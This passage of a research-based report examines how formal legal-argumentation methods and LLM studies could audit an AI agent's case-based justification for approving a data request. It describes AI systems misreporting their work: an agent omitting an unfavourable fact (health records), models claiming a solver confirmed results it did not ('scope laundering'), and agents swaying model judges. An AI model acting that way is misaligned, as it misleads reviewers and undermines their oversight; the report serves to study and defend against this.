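*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes an approach in which the burden of proof also regulates the dialogue, filtering the moves each side may make and ending it by determining the winner. Both functions would be useful in an audit. Without a filter, an agent that can generate replies faster than its opponent may win by outlasting it. Limiting the number of moves would be no better, because a limit of five favours approval of N but a limit of six does not.

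A better filter would require every reply to cite either a verifiable fact or a past decision on the point. Move 2 passes because the health records are a fact about N. Move 3 fails because anonymisation did not prevail over health records in any decided case. The improved version, in which the agreement cancels the health records, fails for the same reason. The exchange would therefore stop after move 2, leaving open whether a confidentiality agreement, with or without anonymisation, is enough when the data are health records.

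At that point the program should put the question to the reviewer rather than treat either side's silence as a concession. Courts do much the same. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) explain in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* that judges who find no precedent must state a preference themselves, and that this preference then governs later cases.

### Where preferences and values come from

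A ranking of the two arguments about N would also break the tie, but ASPIC+ takes the ranking as an input and allows almost any ranking. Prakken and colleagues proved that the conclusions their system accepts together are consistent with each other. This holds whether the ranking favours approval or refusal, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues try to get more guidance from past decisions. They assume that a factor favours one side because deciding for that side promotes some social value. Past decisions then show which values matter more, and this ranking can settle new cases with different factors.

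A dispute between two commercial fishermen illustrates the idea. Young was closing his net around a catch when Hitchens went in and took the fish. Young could cite *Keeble*, in which a man who made his living by catching ducks won against a neighbour who had maliciously frightened them away. Neither Young nor Keeble had physical possession of the animals, and a rule that only possession counts would have kept the law clear. The court ranked earning a living above legal clarity when it found for Keeble. But Hitchens was also earning his living, so that value supported both sides and cancelled out. Legal clarity then decided the case for Hitchens, who did win.

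The same method can be used to decide N. Suppose approval promotes useful research when the data are anonymised or an agreement is in place. Refusal promotes control over the data when the recipient is an outsider, and patients' privacy when the data include health records. The reviewer ranked research above control by approving K1, and privacy above research by refusing K2 because of the health records. Approving N would promote research and refusing it would promote both control and privacy, so the record now favours refusal.

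However, this result depends on assigning anonymisation and the agreement to the same value, so that having both counts no more than having one. If the organisation decided that agreements promote a separate value, accountability, N would be undecided again, because the reviewer has never compared accountability with privacy. Whoever assigns factors to values can therefore decide N without mentioning N.

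Comparing sets of values requires fewer cases than comparing sets of factors. Five values form 32 possible sets, and Bench-Capon and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 cases would in principle be enough to justify every comparison between them. CATO's factors would require far more cases than anyone could collect. But if each value can be promoted either strongly or weakly, the number of comparisons rises from about 1,000 to about a million.

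People also disagree about how strongly a decision promotes a value. In *California v. Carney* (1985), police searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant. On Bench-Capon and colleagues' reading, the majority of the Supreme Court thought the claim to privacy was weak for a motor home in use as a vehicle, but would have been strong for one in a trailer park, as for a house. The schemes take such judgments as given. Different audiences may also rank the values themselves differently. A formal system can record each ranking and compute its consequences, but someone with authority has to choose which ranking to use.

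### When the factors themselves are in dispute

None of the five moves attacked a premise. Prakken and colleagues treat the factors in each case as axioms, which nobody can challenge. This is a reasonable simplification for published court decisions that a neutral analyst has coded. In an audit, it would prevent anyone from challenging the agent's own description of N.

In *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore make each factor the conclusion of a further argument. This argument has three premises: the new case has a certain fact, there is a justification for treating some reference fact as an instance of the factor, and the new fact points to the factor at least as strongly as the reference fact does.

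The main example is *Pierson v. Post*, the fox case from the baseball trial. Post was chasing a fox with horse and hounds when Pierson killed it and took it. Whether Post had "caught" the fox depends on where his chase falls on a dimension that runs from seeing an animal, through hot pursuit, wounding and inevitable capture, to physical possession. If an authority says that wounding is enough, inevitable capture is enough too, but hot pursuit isn't.

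We can treat "anonymised" in the same way. Suppose the reviewer once ruled that data stripped of names, dates of birth and postcodes counted as anonymised. If the data in N have no names but still include postcodes, they fall short of that standard, so the ruling does not support listing factor a for N.

Atkinson and colleagues allow four kinds of justification, each open to its own kinds of attack. A precedent may come from a lower court, a legal commentary may be out of date, and a definition may be too broad. The fourth kind, a contention, is a claim made without independent support. They suggest ranking precedents first and contentions last. An agent that describes data as anonymised without citing a ruling or definition has offered only a contention.

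Some factors depend on two quantities. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of a company that gains a competitive advantage by using a stolen secret, which saves it time and money. Savings of 8 months and $500,000 counted as an advantage in one precedent, as did savings of 24 months and $100,000 in another. If m is the money saved in units of $100,000 and t is the time saved in months, the line 4m + t = 28 passes through both precedents. The factor applies to a company that saved $300,000 and 20 months, which is above the line, but not to one that saved $300,000 and 14 months, which is below it.

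This lets the schemes represent trade-offs, which the models of precedent leave out. But two precedents don't determine where the boundary lies. One of Bench-Capon and Atkinson's critical questions is whether someone could draw it less tightly, and a slightly lower boundary would include the second company too.

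## From a written description to a list of factors

Every formal test so far starts from a list of factors, but an agent justifies its recommendation in prose. For N it might write, "This outside laboratory has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the data are anonymised. You approved a similar request in March." Before a program can check this claim, somebody has to choose the factors that count, decide which of them apply to each case, and grade any that come in degrees. A mistake in any of these steps can change the verdict, and the formal models can't detect it.

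### What one wrong label costs

N has the factors {a, b, x, y}, and the record does not force a decision either way. The table shows what happens if an extractor (a person or program that turns a description into factors) gets one of the five labels wrong. The result model and the reason model give the same outcome in every row.

| Mistake | List for N | Outcome under the record |
|---|---|---|
| misses a (anonymised) | {b, x, y} | free |
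| misses b (agreement) | {a, x, y} | refusal forced |
| adds e (revocable access) | {a, b, e, x, y} | free |
| misses x (outside recipient) | {a, b, y} | free |
| misses y (health records) | {a, b, x} | approval forced |

Leaving b off the list makes N identical to K2, so the laboratory loses a request that the reviewer might have approved. Leaving y off is worse, because N then matches K1 and the models force approval.

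If a program gets each label right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that n labels are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. Comparing two requests on five factors takes ten labels, and all ten are correct about 60% of the time. The chance falls to about 36% for twenty labels, and to about 26% for a single case described by CATO's 26 factors. To get all 26 right in 95% of cases, the program would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per label.

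Real errors tend to cluster, because a confusing file causes several. Fully correct lists are therefore more common than the formula implies, though they can't make up more than 95% of all lists. The table also shows that many errors are harmless. But an error in a past case does damage every time somebody cites that case. If the record wrongly listed health records among K1's factors, K1 would force approval of N and of every other request with both a and b.

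### Choosing the list

Legal scholars usually find the factors for an area of law by reading hundreds of decisions. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, tested how much of this work a language model can do. In the cases they used, police had detained American drivers on suspicion of drug trafficking, and the courts had to decide whether the suspicion was reasonable. The researchers already had an expert list of factors for these cases, such as nervous behaviour and unusual travel plans, but did not show it to the models.

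The researchers gave the models 50 opinions in batches of ten, along with a definition of a factor and an example from trade-secret law. The output was rough and repetitive. Either a language model or a person new to the subject then merged and refined it into a final list. To compare the lists, they had models label cases using each one and measured how well the labels predicted the courts' conclusions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

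When Llama 3 labelled the cases, the list refined by a person scored 0.56 and 0.46 with two prediction methods, while the list refined by a model scored 0.24 and close to zero. Expert labels based on the expert list scored 0.56 and 0.66. But when GPT-4o labelled the cases, neither of the new lists was consistently better. A small amount of human refinement can evidently improve the results a lot, but the benefit depends on which model applies the list.

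Prediction is also a lenient test, because a feature can predict an outcome without being a reason for it. Every new list, including the one refined by a person, contained features with no legal relevance. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts mention constantly. It bears on whether to believe the officer's testimony, but it isn't a reason to suspect a driver. In a record of data requests, a model might list the requester's seniority because it keeps appearing in reviewers' notes.

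CATO's designers used a stricter standard. Bench-Capon explains that they created no factor for a plaintiff who had disclosed nothing to outsiders, because they found no judge who had called this a strength. An organisation could likewise add a factor only when a reviewer has given it as a reason.

### Deciding which factors apply

Once the factors are listed, the extractor has to match them to the text. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of drug cases, Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 nearly the same written guidelines that human annotators use. The model labelled each sentence of a court opinion with one of 18 factors or with none.

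GPT-4 agreed with a legal expert on 80% of sentences, but about 90% of the sentences contained no factor, so a program that never found one would have agreed with the expert more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label is so common, and a measure designed for that situation gave 0.77.

For an audit, agreement on each case's list of factors matters more than agreement on sentences. Gray and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of factors on both lists by the number on at least one. GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the expert. Law students scored 0.73 without help and 0.79 when they started from GPT-4's suggestions. An extractor that missed only y in N would score 0.75 (three out of four), which is above the unaided students' average, but the omission would still turn an open question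 into a forced approval.

Current models probably label better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but newer evidence suggests that omission is still the typical error. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave language models cases with their factors already listed and asked for arguments. The models seldom invented a factor, with an accuracy above 90%, but they often left out relevant ones. Although writing an argument is a different task from labelling a text, an auditor should still worry about omissions, because a missing con factor makes approval look easier.

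### Factors in a model's activations

A language model may represent a factor internally without including it in its output. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from these activations whether the text contains a given factor.

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested a probe for each of the 26 CATO factors in three small open models. One language model wrote about 7,900 passages of two to four sentences, and others checked them. A human audit of 220 passages found the labels correct on 217. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every factor scored at least 0.998 in every model.

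A classifier that used only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage also had a near-perfect score. The wording alone was therefore enough to identify the factors, and the high scores don't show that the models grasped the legal concepts. Zhang and Ashley propose a harder test, using passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording. For example, a passage might describe security measures taken by somebody other than the plaintiff.

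They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, to look for a few features that carry each factor. Five selected features from a middle layer scored about 0.99 on average, while five random ones scored between 0.53 and 0.58. But some factors shared a feature. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single predictor of both whether a competitor could work out the secret by taking the product apart and whether the defendant had done so. A probe with this weakness might fail to distinguish a laboratory that could sign a confidentiality agreement from one that has.

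We also can't put 0.998 into the error calculation, because it measures how well a probe ranks passages, and the share of labels the probe gets right also depends on the cut-off. Most of the passages were built around a single factor, while the file on N would be much longer and contain four.

### Grading factors that come in degrees

Some factors are matters of degree. The American legal text on which CATO's factors are based refers to the extent of the measures that protected a secret and the amount of money spent developing it. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, reports that with suitable prompts, language models can identify both whether a factor is present and how strongly it applies. One method puts a few graded examples in the prompt, with or without dictionary definitions.

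Coarse grades can hide a difference that changes the result. In the earlier example, the result model left a request free because 30 outsiders would see the data, compared with 20 in K1. If the extractor grades both numbers as "moderate", the two requests look identical and the model forces approval. Misreading 30 as 15 would also force approval. An extractor should therefore copy the number whenever the file gives one.

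Many features, such as the strength of a company's security, have no natural numerical measure. CATO has one factor for a plaintiff that took security measures and an opposing factor for one that took none. Many cases have neither factor, and Bench-Capon infers that the middle of the range is neutral. An extractor then has to find two boundaries, one at each end of the neutral middle. Sometimes a stronger factor applies at the far end of a range. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of disclosure, which counts more heavily against the plaintiff when it puts the secret in the public domain. A checker can do little with a grade of "weak" or "strong" until somebody has fixed such boundaries.

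### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Suppose the laboratory in N has promised to keep all "project data" confidential. Most lawyers would take this to cover the patients' records. But the contract doesn't say that the records are project data, so factor b follows only if we add that assumption.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in real confidentiality agreements. They used strict logic to relabel part of ContractNLI, a public dataset that pairs contracts with statements and records whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither. Under their labels, a contract supports a statement only if the contract cannot be true while the statement is false, and contradicts it only if the two cannot both be true.

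Of the 109 labels that changed, 71 went from "supports" to "neither" and 18 from "contradicts" to "neither". In one example, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude logically that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, a reader must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels and mostly disagreed about whether a text supported a statement or left it open. Careful readers can therefore differ about b even when reading the same contract.

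Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate the contracts and statements into formal logic. A solver (a program that works out what follows from formulas) computed an answer from each translation. The researchers also asked each model to produce the answer from the same formulas by running the solver. All five models' own answers were more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, for example, were right 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the solver and 63% when the model only read the text with the annotation guidelines.

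These higher scores were misleading, because the models often had not carried out the formal reasoning. They would report that a contract supported or contradicted a statement when the solver, given the same formulas, returned "neither". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding the invalid inputs lowers Qwen2.5-72B's rate to 28.6%. If an agent reports that a formal check confirmed its analogy, the auditor should run the check again.

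Running a real solver doesn't fix a bad translation, because the solver treats invented premises as facts. Given a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request, one model added premises about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract.

Wang and colleagues propose that when the solver returns "neither", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result. A lawyer can then accept or reject those assumptions. For N, the reviewer would only have to decide whether the patients' records count as project data, without rereading the contract.

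### Unlisted factors and omitted facts

A new request may contain a relevant fact that no factor covers. Suppose a health insurer bought the laboratory last month. Any reviewer would want to know this, but the list has no factor for it, so N remains {a, b, x, y} and the models' output doesn't change. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues think it is impossible to list every factor in advance, because new cases bring new ones. Their system avoids the need for a fixed list by taking its factors from the new case and asking a language model which of them the past cases share. However, if the agent describes the new case, it also controls which factors the system considers.

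Language models can help find missing factors. In Gray and colleagues' study of factor discovery, Llama proposed "use of disguise or deception", which was not on the expert list. The researchers traced it to an opinion about two boxes wrapped in Christmas paper, in which an officer said that smugglers wrap drugs this way around the holidays to blend in. They had not known about the passage. They think the proposal could be a new factor or a variety of an existing one, suspicious luggage, depending on whether other judges have relied on it. A model can therefore propose a factor, but someone with authority over the list has to accept it. Until then, the checker should pass the unlisted fact to the reviewer and not report that the record settles the case.

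An agent can also leave a listed fact out of its description. Every statement in the justification at the start of this section is true, but it doesn't mention health records. Better extraction can't fix this, because y is not in the text. The extractor has to work from the original request, the contract and the data files, and the agent should not choose which of these the extractor receives.

Probes might show whether the agent had overlooked the fact. Zhang and Ashley suggest that when a model's summary omits a factor, researchers could check whether a probe also fails to find it while the model reads the source. If a probe detected health records that the agent's summary left out, it would be less likely that the agent had simply failed to register them. The check requires access to the model's activations and a reliable probe for the organisation's own factors. It would not show that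 the agent concealed anything on purpose, since a model can carry information it never uses.

### Checking the labels

An organisation can have a second program label the source files without seeing the agent's list. If the agent and the program each miss factor y 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 400 requests. If they tend to make the same errors, both may miss it as often as once in 20, so it makes sense to use a different model for the second reading. In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (2025), Zhang and Ashley had several language-model agents reflect on a legal argument as they produced it. This reduced fabricated and misattributed factors and made fuller use of the facts. But agents that work on a shared draft don't read the facts independently, and they can't restore a fact that was missing from their input.

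Independent readings also add work, because two extractors that each label five factors with 95% accuracy per factor would disagree about at least one label in roughly 39% of requests. Many of these disagreements don't matter. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) presents efficient algorithms for deciding which ones do. It calls a case stable if settling its uncertain features could not change what the record implies. If a case is not stable, a program can identify the features that somebody needs to check.

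For N, only b and y need checking, because if both are present, N is free whatever the other three labels are. The extractors would disagree about b or y in only about 18% of such requests. The other labels still matter when the reviewer decides N, but they don't affect whether the record already determines that decision.

This test also guards against treating doubtful facts as absent. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) separates deciding a case on its certain factors from checking whether uncertain ones could change the result. If y is uncertain, the certain factors of N are {a, b, x}, and they force approval. Checking whether y could change the result shows that the approval depends on the absence of health records. A later paper, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, extends the approach to past cases with missing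 information.

Structured argumentation lets an opponent challenge a label. This works well when the agent has wrongly included a factor, but less well when it has omitted one, because an opponent who sees only the agent's account has no label to challenge. Even when both sides are fully informed, they may not agree. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (2024) points out that trials with several judges often end in a split decision, with the judges disagreeing about the reasons as well as the outcome.

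People can also do the labelling, but this is slow. In the drug-stop research, seven law students took two months to label 211 opinions, which cost several thousand dollars. The students who started from GPT-4's suggestions reported working faster, and their labels were about as good. Gray and colleagues worried that students would simply copy the model, but the students seem not to have done so. They agreed with GPT-4 on 86% of sentences, only slightly more than the expert did. However, these students were told to read every sentence, and a busy reviewer with a hundred requests may be less careful.

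It makes sense to spend most of the human effort on the case base, since errors there carry into every later comparison. Programs could label new requests from the source files, and a person could check the labels that would change the outcome. For N, the reviewer would open the contract to confirm b and the data files to confirm y.

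## How well language models compare cases on their own

The reviewer wouldn't need the factor lists and hierarchies if a second language model could reliably compare N with K1 and K2. That model would have to identify the health records in N, assess whether they matter, and report when neither past case settles the request. Its answer also shouldn't depend on how well the agent argues. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, mostly on legal cases.

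### Finding a difference and judging its importance

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, which supplied the definition of a significant distinction, tests the first two abilities separately. Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of trade-secret cases with four CATO factors each and set three tasks, using 253 pairs for each. In the first, a model had to list all the distinctions between two cases. In the second, it also received CATO's factor hierarchy and had to decide whether a given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. In the third, it had to list all the significant distinctions. A program computed the correct answers from the formal rules.

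| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

Any of these models would almost certainly find y, the health records, if given correct factor lists for N and K1. So an agent that has the correct lists but doesn't mention y could probably have found it.

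The third column looks much worse, partly because the scoring is all or nothing. A model that finds three of four significant distinctions scores the same as one that finds none. But this can't fully explain GPT-5's score, because it judged single distinctions correctly 92% of the time. Two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions, and eight independent judgments at that rate would all be right 52% of the time, but GPT-5 scored only 23%.

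The pairs in the third task may have been harder. The models also made errors in tracing the hierarchy. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, called "identical products" a significant distinction because it missed another factor in the past case, the use of invasive techniques, that supported the same legal issue. The instructions may also have contributed. They allowed a distinction to be downplayed only if the distinction itself gave effective support to a concern, which the formal definition doesn't require. A model that followed the instructions exactly could therefore, in principle, be marked wrong.

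Longer reasoning didn't indicate a better answer. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and his co-authors describe this as a consistent pattern, although in their figures Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on its correct answers. The difficult pairs probably led to both longer reasoning and more errors. A reviewer shouldn't take a long explanation as evidence of care.

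An organisation that has written down its hierarchy has little reason to let a model apply it unaided, because the program that computed the right answers applies the hierarchy exactly.

### When no past case fits

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang and colleagues had eight models write HYPO's three-step arguments. Each of three tests used 30 sets of cases, a set being one new case and two past ones with about 12 factors each. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers computed three scores:

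- Accuracy is 1 − (factors attributed to a case that lacks them ÷ all factors in the three cases).
- Factor use is the number of factors correctly attributed to their cases, divided by all factors in the three cases.
- Abstention is the share of sets without common ground in which the model stopped, as its instructions required, instead of arguing.

The first two columns below come from the standard test, in which the cases did share factors.

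| Model | Accuracy | Factor use | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0% |

We can score the agent's original justification in the same way. N, K1 and K2 have ten factors in total. The agent says that N and K1 share a, b and x, which correctly attributes three factors to each case and none wrongly, so its accuracy is 100% and its factor use is 60%. A check for invented factors would pass this argument, even though the argument omits the health records and the refusal. Low factor use is a better warning, but still a weak one, because a good argument needn't mention everything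 and most of the models had only 500 tokens to cover about 36 factors.

The abstention test showed a more basic problem. Three models never stopped when the cases had no common factors, and Llama-3-70B stopped once in 30 attempts. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop in that situation, then named two factors as shared that were not. When GPT-4o failed to stop, the factors it cited gave no basis for a comparison, but nearly all of them were real, so the accuracy score did not reflect the failure.

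These models are old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. The models had to choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) each passage cited the case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so the correct answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly picked a holding in 38% of those passages, the lowest rate among six generative models, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 86%. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were cheap versions, so the strongest models would probably make this mistake less often.

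Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of these, picked a wrong holding in 30% of those passages, but it answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was available. Every generative model made that second mistake less than 8% of the time. When a generative model's answer was accepted only if a decision model gave the same answer, the number of wrong citations halved, but more passages had to be sent to a person.

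The tendency to pick the closest match even when no case fits is a serious fault in an agent that searches a record of approvals. N is less extreme than these tests because it shares three factors with each past case, but neither K1 nor K2 settles it. A model with this tendency will tend to cite one of them anyway.

### Following a dispute to its end

In the five moves over N, each reply could reverse the verdict. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can keep track of such reversals. Its 1,440 problems, of twelve kinds, are all based on ASPIC+ and almost all written in symbols. In some, a model must say which claims stand or find the attack that defeated one. In others, it must add rules, premises or preferences that change the outcome. A program computes what follows and scores the answer.

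Gemini 2.5 Pro found all the significant distinctions in 22% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs. At its best setting, it solved 34.5% of Deveci and colleagues' problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4%. The tasks differ, but such a large gain suggests that the 2025 results on significant distinctions understate what current models can do. Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

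Even the best model did much worse on the task most like an audit, finding where the support for a rejected claim fails and which attacks are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, but only 57.5% of its answers were completely correct. An almost correct diagnosis can still mislead a reviewer. If it lists the outside recipient as the obstacle to approving N but omits the health records, the reviewer will ask the agent to answer the wrong objection.

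Models also did worse as the disputes became more complicated. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 88% of problems in the first five levels and 76.5% in the last five, and most other models declined more steeply. Errors clustered in particular problems, so a good average is a poor guide to how a model will handle one difficult request.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the program's scores as the reward. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20% to 53%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing the outcome, where the rate rose from 24% to 80%. On tasks that involve analysing a dispute, it rose only from 16% to 27%. This is one training run on one small model, but the imbalance is worrying for an audit because this kind of training could make an agent much better at constructing winning arguments than at recognising whether they deserve to win.

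### Model judges and skilled advocates

If a language model decides whether N is like K1, the agent will try to persuade it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far models can be persuaded. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either side. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty judge set-ups (some were the same model with more or less reasoning) then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

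The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if only the merits counted. They measured persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials two advocates win out of n against each other. The measure runs from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (one advocate always wins). When each judge heard the pair of advocates that differed most, the stronger one won 63% to 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

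Some of this is legitimate, since a judge should respond to a better argument. In all eight comparisons, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often than the same model without them, so legal content had some influence, although the effect was small. Two law graduates who compared arguments in pairs agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. They rated arguments and did not decide cases, so the study can't show whether human judges are harder to sway.

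A verdict that depends on which side comes first is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials. For the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, this may be ordinary variation between runs. With no arguments to read, it departed from its usual answer 8% of the time at the higher of its two reasoning settings, so two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of trials even if the order stayed the same. The effect of order is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which departed from its usual answer only 3% of the time at its higher setting but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

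A judge can be poor even if the stronger advocate seldom sways it. GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, was among the least persuadable judges by this measure, but it also changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed. When it read an argument for only one side, it abandoned its original answer 82% of the time. It evidently resisted the stronger advocate because it couldn't tell which argument was better.

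The one-sided test is the most relevant here because an agent's justification is also one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it read only an argument for the opposite result, and in 55% when it saw its own earlier answer followed by the same kind of argument. If a reviewer lets the agent reply to a model judge's refusal, the judge is in the second situation. It would be safer to start a new session containing both sides' arguments, run it again with the order reversed, and send the request to a person if the verdicts differ. Matching verdicts would rule out an effect of the order, though the agent's skill at arguing could still have influenced both.

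Larger models in the study were usually harder to sway with a one-sided argument, but scale doesn't protect against every kind of misleading input. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about how European Union laws affect one another, along with source texts that the researchers had altered, for instance by changing the date a law took effect. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading text, they tended to answer from it rather than from what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. An agent that misquoted the record of K1, so that the approved data seemed to include health records, would exploit this weakness. A model judge, like an extractor, therefore needs the original record rather than the agent's summary.

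### Changes of wording

A sound comparison of N with K1 should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing the facts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a similar judgment, whether an ordinary word in a legal text covers a given situation. It put 138 scenarios to 15 models and asked each question in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, the model gave both possible judgments at least once. A few of the wordings caused much of the inconsistency, but even without four of them, the models were unanimous on only 33% of items.

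Research on analogy suggests that language models rely on surface resemblance. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a benchmark of stories on which models did well when two stories were alike on the surface and in structure, but struggled when only the structure matched. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that models often do well on standard analogy problems but show serious limitations when the problems contain many distractors. In Chen and Wang's *ARCANA* (2026), models had to transfer a pattern from a real object or physical process to an abstract grid of cells, and they did distinctly worse than people.

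In an audit, a model that relies on surface wording could err in both directions. If an agent described N in the phrases of K1's approval, the requests would look more alike than they are. An equally strong request from a different department might look unfamiliar because its vocabulary is different. The reviewer can test for this by making two separate changes to N. Rewording it without changing its factors shouldn't affect the model's comparison with K1, but removing only the health records and keeping the rest of the wording should. A program that works on factor lists passes both tests automatically, provided the wording doesn't cause errors when the factors are extracted.

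### The case for relying on a stronger model

Despite these results, one could still argue that formal checks will soon be unnecessary because models are improving. Gemini's score on *ArgGYM* more than doubled between 2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash, and Deveci and colleagues more than doubled a small model's score by training it. Models may already do better than people on simple word analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), raters preferred the models' completions to people's overall. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ...", models offered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

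The tests on which models did worst also measure something narrower than good judgment. Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors, the hierarchy and the strength of every link, so a model could succeed only by applying their rules. A model that gave a link a different strength would lose marks, even if most lawyers agreed with the change. A low score therefore shows that a model is bad at following a specified procedure, but the model may still be good at judging which differences matter.

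A fixed list also misses facts that nobody anticipated, such as a health insurer's recent purchase of the laboratory, but a capable model reading the file might well raise them. Even small models may have something like the necessary concepts. Zhang and Ashley could read CATO's factors from the models' activations, though wording may explain much of that result.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary legal tasks make models look better than they are. A model may have seen similar disputes in its training data and may repeat a known analysis without being able to work through an unfamiliar dispute. An organisation's own record of approvals is unlikely to be in the training data, so its requests are closer to unfamiliar disputes. But the advocates of stronger models are right that artificial cases can't settle the question. A fairer test would give models complete files and ask experienced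 reviewers whether the differences the models raised were important. The reviewers would often disagree, as the law graduates did, which would make relevance hard to score.

The argument from relevance is strongest when the task is to find considerations that the list has missed, and a reviewer should use the best model available for that task. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and the reviewer can check the insurer's purchase independently. The argument is weaker for the agent's actual claim, that K1 already justifies approving N. The reviewer has never weighed a confidentiality agreement against health records, so even the most skilled model could not infer the answer from K1 and K2.

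## Joining a language model to an argumentation solver

A capable model reading the file on N might detect that a health insurer has bought the laboratory, but it may also fail to track which objections somebody has answered. A solver, the program that computes which arguments survive attack, is suited to that tracking. Deveci and colleagues compared their solver with one that another group had written independently, and the two agreed on the status of every claim across 11,400 evaluations. But a solver can't read a contract, so somebody has to supply its arguments.

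Several research groups have therefore combined language models with argumentation solvers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) divides the work into four stages. The system constructs arguments and the relations between them, assigns strengths or preferences, computes which arguments stand, and turns the result into a decision. The solver does the third stage, and designers have to choose how much of the other three to leave to the model.

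*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a small role and uses only the solver to determine what follows from the rules. Its public tool lets people explore disputes such as the baseball case, which it represents with 77 arguments and 24 attacks in a close relative of ASPIC+. A user can type a new rule in plain English, and the language model translates it into a formal candidate. A program rejects the candidate if it is malformed or refers to something undefined, and the model gets up to three attempts. The user then sees the rule both as a sentence and in formal notation, and decides whether to apply it.

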